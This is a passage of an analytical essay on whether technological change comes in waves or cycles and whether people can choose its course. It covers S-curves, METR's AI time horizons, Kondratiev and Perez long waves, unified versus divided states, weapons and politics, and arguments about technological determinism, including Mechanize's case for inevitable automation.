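Imagine a series of technologies for the same job, each with a ceiling ten times as high as the last. Each follows an S-curve,

capacity = *K*/(1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

where *K* is the ceiling, *m* is the year in which the technology gets halfway to it, and *r* describes how steep the curve is. Suppose that *r* is 0.4, that a new technology reaches its halfway point every 20 years, and that total capacity is the sum of all the curves. If one of the halfway points comes in year 10, the total grows like this:

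| Years | Growth per year | Total at the end (starting from 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 13% | 1.8 |
| 5–10 | 22% | 4.8 |
| 10–15 | 11% | 8.0 |
| 15–20 | 5% | 10 |
| 20–25 | 13% | 18 |
| 25–30 | 22% | 48 |

The growth rate rises and falls in every wave, but the total increases exactly tenfold every 20 years. A curve through the totals at 20-year intervals, called the envelope, is therefore exponential, with average growth of 12% a year.

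Now suppose that the first tenfold increase takes 40 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Average growth goes from 6% a year to 12%, then 26%, then 58%. This envelope is superexponential and would reach infinity after 80 years. There are still waves, but growth in the slow phase of the fourth wave (roughly 20% a year) is faster than in the fast phase of the first (roughly 10%). Waves in the pace of change are therefore compatible with acceleration, which would show up as waves that come closer together or get taller.

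Computer hardware seems to have improved in this way. *The real cost of sequencing* describes decades of roughly exponential progress in hardware as the sum of many S-curves. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) found six waves in the number of transistors per square millimetre between 1959 and 2013. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three.

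Burg and Ausubel's six waves reached their halfway points in 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008, so the waves weren't coming closer together. When they fitted two exponentials instead, the doubling time lengthened from 17 months to 33. The six waves fitted better, even after a penalty for their extra parameters. But Burg and Ausubel searched for steep rises followed by several nearly flat years, so they were likely to find plateaus. The data also come from only two companies, Fairchild Semiconductor for the early chips and Intel for the later ones, so some flat years may reflect when those companies chose to release new products.

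### The view from halfway up

An observer halfway up an S-curve may not know that it is an S-curve. The table shows a curve with a ceiling of 100 and the exponential that best fits its six values up to the halfway point.

| Years from the halfway point | S-curve | Fitted exponential |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| −8 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| −6 | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| −4 | 16.8 | 15.0 |
| −2 | 31.0 | 29.4 |
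| 0 | 50.0 | 57.6 |
| +10 | 98.2 | 1,660 |

Up to the S-curve's halfway point, it and the exponential never differ by more than about 15%. If the measurements are no more accurate than that, an observer can't tell the two curves apart, yet ten years later the exponential is 17 times as high as the S-curve. With perfect data, the observer could see the percentage growth rate falling, but not whether another S-curve was about to begin.

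The same problem affects measurements of AI. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a human expert an hour. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 models and put its halfway point at 6 June 2025. They conceded that the data alone couldn't rule out continued exponential growth.

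Later models have ruled out that S-curve. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after the supposed halfway point, had a horizon of about three and a half hours by METR's estimate. An S-curve levels off at twice its halfway value, so this one's ceiling could hardly have been above seven hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-examines METR's chart, which ends in May 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose horizon METR put at 16 hours or more.

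Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic abilities of language models and one for the newer technique of training them to reason step by step. The first curve reached its halfway point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. In this model, growth looks exponential while the second curve takes over from the first, but it ends unless researchers make another breakthrough. METR's chart can't yet be used to test that prediction, because METR says its current tasks don't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

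### Fifty-year waves in whole economies

In the 1920s, the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev noticed what looked like waves of about 50 years in prices, interest rates, trade, and the production of coal and iron in several Western economies. The upswings ran from about 1790 to the 1810s, from the late 1840s to the early 1870s, and from the 1890s to the First World War. During the downswings between them, production usually kept growing, but more slowly. Kondratiev attributed the waves mainly to investment. He also observed that people made many important inventions during downswings but applied most of them widely only in the next upswing.

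Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Business Cycles* (1939) that innovation is the main cause of these cycles. He distinguished innovation, the entrepreneur's work of bringing something new to market, from invention, which only requires making it work. Once a few entrepreneurs have shown that railways are profitable, for example, others copy them and invest heavily, and the economy grows faster. Competition then drives profits down, investment falls, and growth slows.

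The waves form a cycle only if each slowdown encourages the next group of innovations. The economist Gerhard Mensch argued in the 1970s that it does, because firms will risk money on something new when their old products stop making a profit. That may be true of some firms, but a depression also leaves firms with less money to risk.

### Perez's five revolutions

Perez has a more detailed theory. She identifies five technological revolutions, each a group of connected technologies that changes how the whole economy works.

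| Start | First event | Main technologies | Cheap input | New infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Richard Arkwright's cotton mill opens in England | Mechanised textiles | Water power | Canals |
| 1829 | The *Rocket* locomotive passes its trial | Steam engines and railways | Coal | National railways |
| 1875 | Andrew Carnegie's steel plant opens in Pittsburgh | Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | Steel | Transcontinental railways and steamship routes |
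| 1908 | Ford builds the first Model T | Cars and mass production | Oil | Roads and electricity networks |
| 1971 | Intel announces its microprocessor | Computers and telecommunications | Microelectronics | The internet |

Each revolution begins with an installation phase. Investors pay for experiments and new infrastructure, old industries decline, and speculation produces a financial bubble. After the bubble bursts, governments come under pressure to regulate finance and create institutions suited to the new technologies. In the deployment phase that follows, the technologies spread through the economy and more people benefit. Eventually markets fill up and the possibilities run out, so investors look for something new. Technology Magazine's *What is Carlota Perez's deployment framework?* (2026) puts the whole sequence at 50 to 60 years.

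This would be a true cycle, because each phase helps bring on the next. But the revolutions aren't speeding up, since they started 58, 46, 33 and 63 years apart. These dates also depend on which event is chosen to mark the start of each revolution. Perez has dated the fourth both from the Model T and from Ford's assembly line in 1913.

The fifth revolution is the hardest for Perez's theory to explain. The dot-com bubble burst in 2000 and the housing bubble several years later, and either might have marked the end of installation. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who has known Perez since 2005, has occasionally asked her when deployment would begin, and she has consistently answered that the necessary financial corrections hadn't happened yet. In *Articles and Blogs*, on her website, she attributes the delay mainly to China and to a global financial system that has become disconnected from production.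 These may be good explanations, but her theory is very hard to refute if it can extend a phase for decades.

Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, argues that AI is part of this fifth revolution, not the start of a sixth, because it depends on microprocessors and the internet. She compares it to plastics, which transformed many industries in the middle of the mass-production era without starting a new one. But she notes that electricity and early computers appeared before the revolutions in which they became central. AI might likewise become central to a sixth revolution that combines it with biotechnology and new materials.

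Other long-wave theorists expect the next wave sooner. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2017) predicted that a sixth wave would begin around the 2020s, led by medicine and including robotics and AI. Roodman suggests that AI could cause a growth explosion, which would end the sequence of waves rather than add another to it. Nobody can choose between these views from the first few years of adoption, just as the observer halfway up the S-curve could not tell what would come next.

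### Do the data show long waves?

Korotayev and Tsirel (2010), in *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics*, looked for long waves in the annual growth of world output from 1871 to 2007. Spectral analysis breaks a series into waves of different lengths and measures how much of the variation each accounts for. They found a wave of 52 to 53 years, but in the original data it accounted for only about 5% of the variation and wasn't statistically significant. A wave of 13 to 15 years was stronger, though it may just reflect the time between the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War.

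They then replaced all the growth rates from 1914 to 1946 with a constant. This made the long wave clearer, and a wave that strong would appear by chance about 6% or 7% of the time. That probability fell to between 4% and 5% when they combined the long wave with one a third as long, which they took to be part of the same pattern.

This is weak evidence. The analysis replaced 33 of the 137 annual figures, including the most extreme ones, and the whole series covers fewer than three waves. It also tested several versions of the data, which made a good result more likely to occur by chance.

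Korotayev and Tsirel also compared average growth in the supposed upswings and downswings:

| Period | Phase | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1895–1913 | Upswing | 2.6% |
| 1914–1946 | Downswing | 1.5% |
| 1947–1973 | Upswing | 4.8% |
| 1974–1991 | Downswing | 3.1% |
| 1992–2007 | Upswing | 3.5% |

The averages alternate as the theory predicts, but researchers set the boundaries after seeing when growth had been fast or slow. Even if the waves are real, they could be waves around a rising trend, because growth was faster in the downswing after 1973 than in the upswing before 1914.

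Smoothing data can create waves too. Kondratiev first removed a long-term trend from his data and then took moving averages of what was left. Suppose an economy grows by 3% every year except for one year in which it shrinks by 6%. A nine-year moving average shows growth of 2% for nine years in a row, so a single bad year looks like a long slump. Eugen Slutsky, who worked at Kondratiev's institute in Moscow, showed in 1927 that moving totals of random lottery numbers can look very much like business cycles.

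Other tests have given mixed results. Several researchers found faster growth in the upswings, but others found no long waves in world or national production. Rainer Metz reported long waves in 1992 and later withdrew the finding. Waves in prices have more support, but they disappeared after the Second World War. *Wavelet Estimation of Kondratieff Waves* describes a more basic objection, that there are too few observations for a rigorous spectral test. Statistical methods can do little about this, since another wave takes 50 years.

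The latest upswing is a particular problem for theories based on innovation. Inoue and Chase-Dunn (2019) recount in *A Multilevel Spiral model of Sociocultural Evolution* that some researchers attribute it mostly to the rise of China and India, while the writer Paul Mason denies that productivity recovered at all. Korotayev, Bilyuga and Shishkina (2020) found in *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics* that developing countries now produce the wave in world growth, whereas rich countries used to. But much of the growth in developing countries comes from adopting technologies that already exist elsewhere, and a wave of adoption isn't evidence that inventions arrive in clusters.

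### Who controls computers and communications

People often describe the history of computing as a pendulum. In the 1960s, specialists ran an organisation's programs on a central mainframe. From the late 1970s, personal computers let people run their own. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet, and much of the world's computing has since moved into data centres owned by a few large companies.

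This history contains only two reversals, and the direction of each depends on what one measures:

| | Mainframes | Personal computers | Cloud services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where computing takes place | One central machine | People's desks | Data centres, laptops and phones |
| Who decides which programs run | Specialists | Mostly users | Users, within limits set by providers and app stores |
| Who dominates the market | IBM | Microsoft and Intel | Amazon, Microsoft and Google |

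Personal computers decentralised the first two, but a few companies dominated the market throughout. The cloud did not restore the computing conditions of the 1960s, because an ordinary phone is far more powerful than a mainframe was then.

Prices explain much of the movement between centralised and decentralised computing. Cheap microprocessors made it practical to put a computer on every desk, and cheap, fast connections later made it practical to use one far away. Neither fall in price was a reaction to computing having become too centralised or too decentralised. But the problems of each arrangement also played some part. Employees bought personal computers partly because they were tired of waiting for the computing department, and companies moved files back to central servers partly because maintaining thousands of separate machines was expensive. This resembles the way companies alternate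 between centralised and decentralised organisation, though two reversals are too few to establish a cycle.

Electricity also shows how one technology can decentralise and centralise at once. Perez notes that electric motors let factories run machines separately instead of driving them all together through belts, and made small powered workshops possible. But many of those workshops bought their electricity from large central power stations. She describes the principles of the mass-production era as "centralisation" and those of the computer age as "decentralised integration". Yet her later article says that new giant monopolies are typical of the middle of a revolution, so her theory doesn't predict a simple shift from centralisation to decentralisation.

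In *The Master Switch* (2010), the American law professor Tim Wu argued that communications industries move from open to closed. They begin with hobbyists and small firms, then come under the control of a monopoly or a few large companies until an invention or the government opens them again. His examples, mostly American, include the telephone, radio, film and the internet.

The telephone industry fits this pattern well. After Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired in the 1890s, thousands of rival companies and cooperatives sprang up, and by 1907 they had about half of America's telephones. AT&T, the successor to Bell's company, bought many of them, and by the 1930s it had about four-fifths of the country's telephones. It gave up its local networks in 1984 to settle a government lawsuit. Several of the resulting companies later merged, and one of them bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

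Wu explains why industries close better than why they reopen. A telephone is more useful if it reaches more people, so customers prefer the largest network and help it grow. There is no equally reliable reason for a monopoly to end. Wu argues that monopolists suppress inventions that threaten them, which would make reopening less likely. The telephone industry opened up once because patents expired and once because the government sued.

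His conclusion also depends on the cases he chose. In much of Europe, the state took over the telephone network, so the industry closed without one firm outcompeting the rest. Email has stayed open in that anyone can still set up a mail server and exchange messages with everyone else, though a few companies now handle most people's mail.

None of these changes of control made people forget how to build telephones or computers, but they could affect what people were able to do with them. Until 1968, AT&T could forbid customers to attach other companies' equipment to its network. After the federal regulator overturned that rule, other companies could sell answering machines and modems to AT&T's customers.

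## Whether unified or divided states invent more

AT&T could keep other companies' equipment off its network, and an emperor could similarly block new ideas across a whole empire. If invention suffers under a single ruler, and states alternate between unity and division, then technological change should slow during unity and speed up during division. But unity could also help invention, since a large state can keep the peace and pay for research.

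### Ten thousand years of weapons

The broadest test is the study of military technology by Turchin and colleagues, who also asked whether large, well-organised states developed better weapons. For each of their 35 regions, they recorded which of the 46 technologies the ruling polity used in each century, counting only those used on a significant scale. They grouped the technologies into metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, animals and fortifications, and combined these into a single score.

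They then used conditions in one century to predict the score in the next:

score now = constant + effect of the score a century ago + effects of other conditions a century ago + error

Using earlier conditions reduces the risk of mistaking a result of better weapons for their cause. Turchin and colleagues tried every combination of predictors and kept the one that fitted best after penalizing each extra predictor.

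| Predictor, a century earlier | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| The region's own score | 1.043 |
| The square of that score | −0.175 |
| Iron and cavalry | 0.047 |
| World population | 0.039 |
| Scores of regions with related languages | 0.037 |
| Closeness to the Silk Routes | 0.027 |
| Farm yields | 0.020 |

The coefficients are in standard deviations. If world population is one standard deviation higher, a region's score a century later is 0.039 standard deviations higher. This difference is small but can add up over many centuries. The result for farm yields is the least reliable. Iron and horses also count towards the score, but the results hardly changed when Turchin and colleagues left metals and animals out of the score.

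The size of a state, measured by its population, territory, largest town and levels of hierarchy, didn't improve the prediction. Neither did its sophistication, measured by its government, infrastructure, records and money. Larger and more sophisticated states tended to have better weapons, but size and sophistication didn't lead to further gains in the next century. Arabia had only small polities in the early first millennium AD, yet by about 300 they had adopted many of the weapons used elsewhere in Eurasia, as trade with the Persian and Roman empires increased.

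The model accounts for 96% of the variation in scores, mainly because weapons change slowly. When the region's own past and its linguistic relatives are left out, it accounts for 72%. Even that may overstate how well the model explains the scores, because ten of the 35 regions are in the Americas and the Pacific, far from the Silk Routes and without iron weapons or cavalry until Europeans arrived. Part of the result may therefore reflect a general difference between the Old World and everywhere else.

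Turchin and colleagues warn that an unmeasured factor could lie behind their predictors, and that measurements a century apart miss shorter changes. They also didn't separate inventing a weapon from copying it or having a conqueror impose it, which is the most serious limit for comparing unified and divided states. If a small state invents the crossbow and all its neighbours adopt it within a century, they all have the same gain in the data, and the inventor appears to have no advantage. The study also measured each state's size, but not how many rivals it had.

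Weapons are easier to trace than most techniques because wars leave so much evidence, but they aren't typical. Rulers have more reason to copy weapons than clocks, because a state that falls behind in weapons may be conquered. Domestic politics therefore probably matters more for civilian technology than for weapons. Mokyr (2005), in *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development*, puts the design of weapons in a separate category from productive invention, because it helps people take wealth from one another rather than create it.

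### Why division might help inventors

A ruler can ban an idea only within his own borders. Mokyr argues that Europe's division protected inventors even though many rulers were intolerant, because the rulers never agreed on what to suppress. In 1723, the king of Prussia gave the philosopher Christian Wolff 48 hours to leave the country or be hanged. Wolff found a post in Marburg, and in 1740 the next king invited him back. Mokyr also writes in a VoxEU column that people smuggled Galileo's banned books out of Italy and that publishers in Leiden and Strasbourg printed them.

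Suppose that every ruler has an 80% chance of banning a particular idea, and that each decides independently.

| Number of equal-sized states | Chance that at least one allows the idea | Average share of people free to use it at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 20% |

Political division makes a new idea much more likely to survive somewhere, but on average it doesn't give more people access to the idea at first. Division helps only if the idea later spreads from the tolerant states to the others. It doesn't help at all if every ruler obeys the same church and bans the same ideas.

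Mokyr therefore thinks that an intermediate degree of division works best. Isolated islands would have too few customers for new ideas, and a single empire would have too little competition. Europe combined many states with one large market for ideas, because its scholars shared Latin and later had printing and a better postal service. Machines also had a market larger than any one state. In 1769 Matthew Boulton told James Watt that it wasn't worth making Watt's engine for only three counties, but it was well worth making it for the whole world.

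Rulers also competed to attract talented people. Mokyr gives this less weight than some historians do, because rivalry also brought wars, tariffs and taxes, and successful Britain had some of the heaviest taxes. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues more broadly that the essential condition for modern growth is "competitive fragmentation of power", which includes divisions within societies, such as those between church and state, as well as divisions between states. Heller's *Systemic Inter-State Fragmentation Enabled the European Miracle* reproduces the passage.

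Mokyr collected biographies of 1,185 scientists and other creative people born between 1450 and 1750 to measure how much they moved. They moved 3.7 times on average. Those born in the early sixteenth century moved 4.8 times, and those born in the late seventeenth century 3.3 times. Mokyr considers this decline consistent with his argument, because fewer people had to flee as Europe became more tolerant. But he could equally have taken an increase as a sign that division made it easier to move. Germans moved 5.1 times and Italians only 3.3, although both lived in divided countries. And since only 24 of the people came from the Middle East and Asia, we can't use the data to determine whether Europeans moved more than scholars elsewhere.

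### One frontier or two

Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, suggest a different reason why division might help technology. They first explain why China was so often united. A single authority ruled China for 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800, while Europe had 37 states in 600 and 114 in 1300.

In their model, a continent is a line with people spread evenly along it, and enemies attack from one end or both. Each state chooses where to put its capital and how strong an army to pay for. The army gets weaker further from the capital, mainly because soldiers are harder to feed there. The Chinese scholar Shen Kuo calculated in the eleventh century that a soldier with one porter to carry food could march for 18 days, but a 31-day march required three porters.

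As a simplified example, suppose the continent yields 100 units of tax, an army costs the square of its strength, and the army loses 6 units of strength over half the length of the continent. Each state has to stop the enemy at the frontier, and we can ignore what the states spend on fighting each other.

| Strength needed | One empire with 100 units of tax | Two states with 50 units each |
|---|---|---|
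| 8 at one end | Pays 64 and survives | The frontier state needs 64 and goes bankrupt |
| 5 at both ends | Needs 121 and goes bankrupt | Each pays 25 and survives |

An empire with one dangerous frontier can put its capital there and use taxes from the whole continent. With two, it has to defend both from the middle, and needs an army with a strength of 11 to have 5 left at each end.

China's main enemies were nomads from the northern steppe, while Vikings, Magyars and Muslim armies attacked Europe from several directions. To test the model, Ko and colleagues compared nomadic attacks with political unity in China in each decade from 220 BC to 1839. An extra attack lowered the estimated probability that China was united in the same decade by 1.2 percentage points, but raised it by 2 points in the following decade. In the long run, each extra attack per decade was associated with a 6 to 8 point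 higher probability of unity. They couldn't repeat the test for Europe because they had only one count of its states per century. The model also doesn't explain why the number of European states kept rising after 1100, when most of the invasions had stopped.

In peacetime, an empire needs less money than competing states. In 1750, taxes were about 12 grams of silver per person in China and 58 in Europe. In the model, lower taxes let the population grow faster, but a defeat also does more damage because the empire protects less of its territory. Ko and colleagues give China's losses during the Mongol conquest as an example. They conjecture that such disasters interrupted invention more often in China than in Europe, because knowledge grows slowly with population but disappears quickly when population falls.

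They didn't count inventions, so this remains a conjecture, but its prediction differs from that of Mokyr's theory. A united China should have invented slowly even in good times if suppression was the main problem, but quickly until disaster struck if the main problem was collapse.

### Song China

The Song dynasty, which ruled from 960 to 1279, fits the second prediction better. It governed perhaps 100 million people through officials who had passed competitive examinations. In the eleventh century, Bi Sheng made movable type, Shen Kuo described the magnetic compass, and a military manual included recipes for gunpowder.

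The government actively promoted new techniques. In 1012 the emperor sent farmers seed for a fast-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam. Later in the century, the official Su Song built a water-driven astronomical clock about 12 metres high in the capital, Kaifeng. The Jurchen, invaders from the north-east, captured the city in 1127 and took the clock. The court fled south and failed to build another, although Su Song's description survived.

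Ko and colleagues quote the historian Eric Jones's view that China nearly industrialised in the fourteenth century, and add that China lost its technological lead after the Mongol conquests. These dates don't fit together well, because the Mongols had finished conquering China by 1279.

Song China also had strong rivals. From 1005 it paid silver and silk every year to the Liao state on its northern border, and it fought repeated wars with Western Xia in the north-west. War encouraged some of its inventions. In 1132, during the fighting that followed the Jurchen invasion, defenders of the city of De'an used fire lances, which sprayed burning gunpowder from a tube and were ancestors of the gun. Song China therefore shows that a large centralised state can be inventive, but it doesn't rule out that competition between states helps.

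Yasheng Huang, a professor at MIT, thinks in ChinaTalk's *Autocracy and Stagnation* that China was most inventive while it was divided from 220 to 581, after the Han dynasty and before the Sui. Huang and four co-authors used a new database of Chinese inventions going back to the fourth century BC. Stanford REAP's *Lessons of History*, a summary of one of his talks, describes the link between empire and technological decline as a correlation that is only potentially causal.

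These periods are hard to compare fairly. The population was much smaller after the fall of the Han, so counting inventions per person favours the divided centuries. Counting surviving descriptions favours the Song, because printers were making many more books by then. China also had only one division this long, so the inventiveness of those centuries could be due to something else about them, such as the spread of Buddhism.

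Centralisation alone can't explain why China was so inventive in the eleventh century and much less so later. In *An interview with Joel Mokyr, author of A Culture of Growth*, Mokyr told Persaud that China in 1500 was in many ways as advanced as Europe, but that powerful officials kept new thinking from taking hold. However, officials were also powerful under the Song dynasty, which ruled during the inventive eleventh century.

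### Divided regions that didn't industrialise

India, the Middle East and Africa were also divided for much of their history, and Mokyr concedes in his VoxEU column that division wasn't enough to make them industrialise. He argues that Europe differed because it also had a shared market for ideas.

But the Middle East also had a community of scholars that crossed political borders. Scholars from Spain to Central Asia wrote in Arabic and moved between courts. Ibn Khaldun, for example, was born in Tunis, worked for rulers in Fez and Granada, and died in Cairo. Mokyr could reply that Europe had printing, which Arabic readers got much later. Printing may well have mattered, but each extra condition makes his theory harder to test, because the Industrial Revolution began only once.

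Division can't explain the timing either. Western Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years before the Industrial Revolution. Division may have made the Revolution possible, but something else must have changed in the eighteenth century. And because division lasted throughout those thousand years, it can't have made the pace of invention rise and fall during them.

### Do weapons decide who rules?

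Technology might instead drive political change. In the essay "You and the Atom Bomb" (1945), George Orwell argued that expensive weapons, such as tanks and bombers, favour despotism, while cheap and simple ones, such as muskets and rifles, give ordinary people a chance. The American historian Carroll Quigley developed a similar theory in *Weapons Systems and Political Stability* (1983).

If they are right, politics could alternate even though technology never goes backward. Suppose a new kind of weapon becomes dominant every two centuries, and that it is sometimes expensive and sometimes cheap. Power would move back and forth between a few people and many, even though nobody forgets how to make the old weapons. This would be a true cycle only if expensive and cheap weapons each led people to develop the other. Turchin and colleagues note that armour improved as bows and crossbows became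 more powerful, so weapons do provoke responses, but that doesn't mean their costs should alternate.

Cannon are some of the best evidence for the theory. In 1449 and 1450, the French king recaptured Normandy from the English in about a year, helped by siege guns that few nobles could afford. Engineers then designed low, thick-walled fortresses that could withstand cannon, and Europe stayed divided. Research by Gennaioli and Voth, cited by Ko and colleagues, found that changes in warfare led some European states, but not all, to invest in stronger government.

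Muskets and iron weapons fit this pattern less well. Louis XIV ruled France as an absolute monarch and had an army of several hundred thousand men, most of them carrying muskets. Muskets were cheap, but it was expensive to train, feed and supply a regiment. Iron ore is much more common than the tin needed for bronze, so iron made it possible to arm more people. Yet the Persian, Roman and Han empires, which all used iron weapons, were larger than any Bronze Age state.

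The cost of a weapon also depends on where people live. Ko and colleagues point out that horses bred on the steppe were hardier, so cavalry was cheap for herders, who kept horses anyway, but expensive for Chinese rulers. If nomadic attacks encouraged China to unite, cavalry gave power both to ordinary herders on the steppe and to emperors in China.

Turchin gives horses an even larger role in Complexity Science Hub's *What drove the invention of military technologies?*. He says that riding, and the weapons and fortifications that followed, were among the most important causes of the huge empires of the first millennium BC. He attributes this to the 2021 study, but its regression predicts weapons, not empires, so the claim needs support from other research.

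The cost of weapons alone can't explain how power was distributed in medieval Europe. A knight's horse and armour were expensive, which kept peasants from holding power, but many lords shared it because their castles were hard to capture. Cost may therefore affect how many people within a society have power, while the balance between attack and defence, which Quigley considered along with cost, affects how large a territory one ruler can hold.

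Rulers can also decide who has weapons. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was uniting Japan, ordered his officials to confiscate swords and guns from peasants. In such cases, central power causes unequal access to weapons rather than resulting from it.

Even if expensive weapons favour the rich, they may not make large states last much longer. In a simulation of chiefdoms by Gavrilets and colleagues, making wealth more decisive in war lengthened the average life of large chiefdoms only modestly. Orwell and Quigley's theory is plausible for particular weapons, but most of the evidence for it consists of selected examples. A proper test would estimate the cost of the main weapons in many societies before looking at how centralised those societies were.

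### When political cycles cancel out

Even if politics strongly affects invention in each region, the global pace may hardly change. Suppose there are ten regions, and technology in each grows by 3% a year under good political conditions and by 1% under bad ones. Each region spends half its time under each set of conditions. The world's pace is the average of the regional rates, weighted by each region's contribution to the world's technology.

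| How the regions are related | Average global growth | Typical deviation from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal regions that change independently | 2% | 0.3 points |
| One region contributes half, and all change independently | 2% | 0.5 points |
| All ten change together | 2% | 1 point |

So regional cycles mostly cancel out if there are many regions, none contributes too much, and they don't all change at once. The global pace still depends on how much of the time politics gives regions good conditions. If every region spent three-quarters of its time under good conditions, average growth would be 2.5%.

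The history of weapons is consistent with this sort of cancelling. Turchin and colleagues found that after the fourth millennium BC, scores in most of the leading regions rose together at an almost linear pace, although empires kept rising and falling. The lead passed from one region to another, and some regions lost technologies for a time. We can't infer from the linear trend whether technology as a whole was accelerating, because the score counts items on a fixed list. With only one reading per century, the data would also miss most political swings lasting a few decades.

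For civilian technology, the conditions are less certain to hold. Buera and colleagues found that one continent or a few countries often produced more than half of the world's innovations, so politics in those places could have affected the global pace of innovation. Disasters can also hit many regions at once, as when the Mongols conquered much of China, Persia and Russia in the thirteenth century.

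For regional losses to cancel out, people must also be able to relearn lost techniques from other regions, but the same contact makes it easier for armies and diseases to spread. The routes that carried gunpowder west across Eurasia probably carried the Black Death too.

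## Whether people can choose the course of technology

Rulers across Eurasia copied gunpowder weapons because they feared neighbours who already had them. Any ruler could refuse the weapons, but perhaps not for long. Some writers conclude from such cases that the course of technology doesn't depend on what people decide.

The idea that people can't choose the course of technology combines two claims. The first is that inventions come in a fixed order, so people can only speed them up or slow them down. The second is that people can't refuse a useful invention once it becomes possible. Either claim could be true without the other. People might have to invent the lens before the telescope, but be free to stop at the lens. Or they might be unable to refuse any useful invention, but able to decide which to look for first.

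Neither claim implies that technological change accelerates. People could follow a fixed path more and more slowly, and they could adopt every useful invention in a century that produces few.

### Ellul's laws and Winner's distinctions

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the most sweeping case that technology is autonomous in *The Technological Society* (1954). By "technique" he meant any method that people adopt for its efficiency, including methods of administration and propaganda as well as machines. He argued that technique augments itself according to two laws. Technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation, and it proceeds geometrically (2, 4, 8, 16). He reasoned that people in many fields take up and combine each new technique, and that techniques cause problems that people solve with more techniques.

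Geometric growth is exponential, so even Ellul's second law doesn't imply a rising growth rate. His first law is hard to test because it applies only "within a given civilisation". The Greeks lost writing for four centuries, but Ellul could answer that their civilisation had ended.

Ellul thought people had little real choice between techniques, because calculating which method is most efficient settles the decision. But people still have to choose which kind of efficiency to calculate. A bus lane is better for moving many people per hour, but a car is better for taking one person from door to door. Ellul responded that modern people had stopped asking what their methods were for. In the foreword to the 1964 American edition, he allowed that a general war, God, or enough people asserting their freedom could still change the course of events. If people can do that, the tendency he described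 is strong but not inevitable.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner examined what people mean when they call technology "out of control". One meaning is drift, in which people's separate choices add up to a result that nobody chose. Millions of families bought cars, for example, and ended up with suburbs where it is hard to live without one. Another is that people who adopt a technology have to supply whatever it needs, such as roads, fuel and traffic police. Winner also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to suit the means they have. An organisation that has finished building one weapon may look for a threat that would justify the next. Finally, some systems are so complex that nobody in charge understands them.

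All of this can be true even if inventions are avoidable. A planning law could have changed the suburbs. In reverse adaptation, the public has lost control of technology, but the organisation still directs it deliberately.

### How competition can replace choice

The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a clearer mechanism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Societies and firms choose different techniques for all sorts of reasons, but military and economic competition removes those whose choices leave them weaker or poorer. In the long run, the techniques that survive are the ones that helped their users compete, regardless of what people preferred.

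Suppose firms with a tenth of an industry's output adopt a new machine, and the others refuse it forever. The refusers' output grows by 2% a year. The table shows the adopters' share of output if the machine gives them a large or small advantage.

| Years | Adopters grow by 5% a year | Adopters grow by 2.3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 50 | 32% | 11% |
| 100 | 67% | 13% |
| 200 | 97% | 17% |

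No firm ever changes its decision about whether to use the machine, but if the machine gives a large advantage, the firms that have it eventually produce nearly everything. If the advantage is small, the firms that refused it still dominate after two centuries.

The mechanism also requires that people who refuse the machine have rivals they can't stop from using it. It wouldn't work on an island with one firm, or in a country whose government could ban the machine. So Dafoe expects technology to look more autonomous over long periods and across many societies than in a single workshop or decade.

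### The argument from Mechanize

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, apply a similar argument to AI. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by advertising jobs for software engineers. An engineer who thinks automation is inevitable has less reason to turn down such a job. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to check the examples. The argument has five premises:

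1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, which limits what people can invent and when.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, someone soon makes the invention, and often several people do.
3. Isolated civilisations invent similar things, so there is often only one efficient solution to a problem.
4. People can refuse a technology that has good substitutes or pays off slowly, but not one that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage.
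5. AI that replaces workers will eventually have such an advantage over AI that assists them.

They illustrate the last premise with cleaning. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, but a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They conclude that full automation is inevitable and that people can only hasten or delay it. As a separate point, they think it would be good because it would bring abundance and medical cures.

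The first premise is true, but it leaves people much more choice than it seems to. If two separate chains each contain ten inventions that have to be made in order, people could still complete the twenty inventions in 184,756 different orders by switching between the chains. Luke Drago gives the example of weapons in *Technocalvinism*, a reply on the Cosmos Institute's blog. People don't need bigger arrows before they can build bigger shields, so they can choose to work on defence first.

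### Several inventors at once

Barnett and colleagues support the second premise with famous cases of simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of making aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany had jet engines running in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science.

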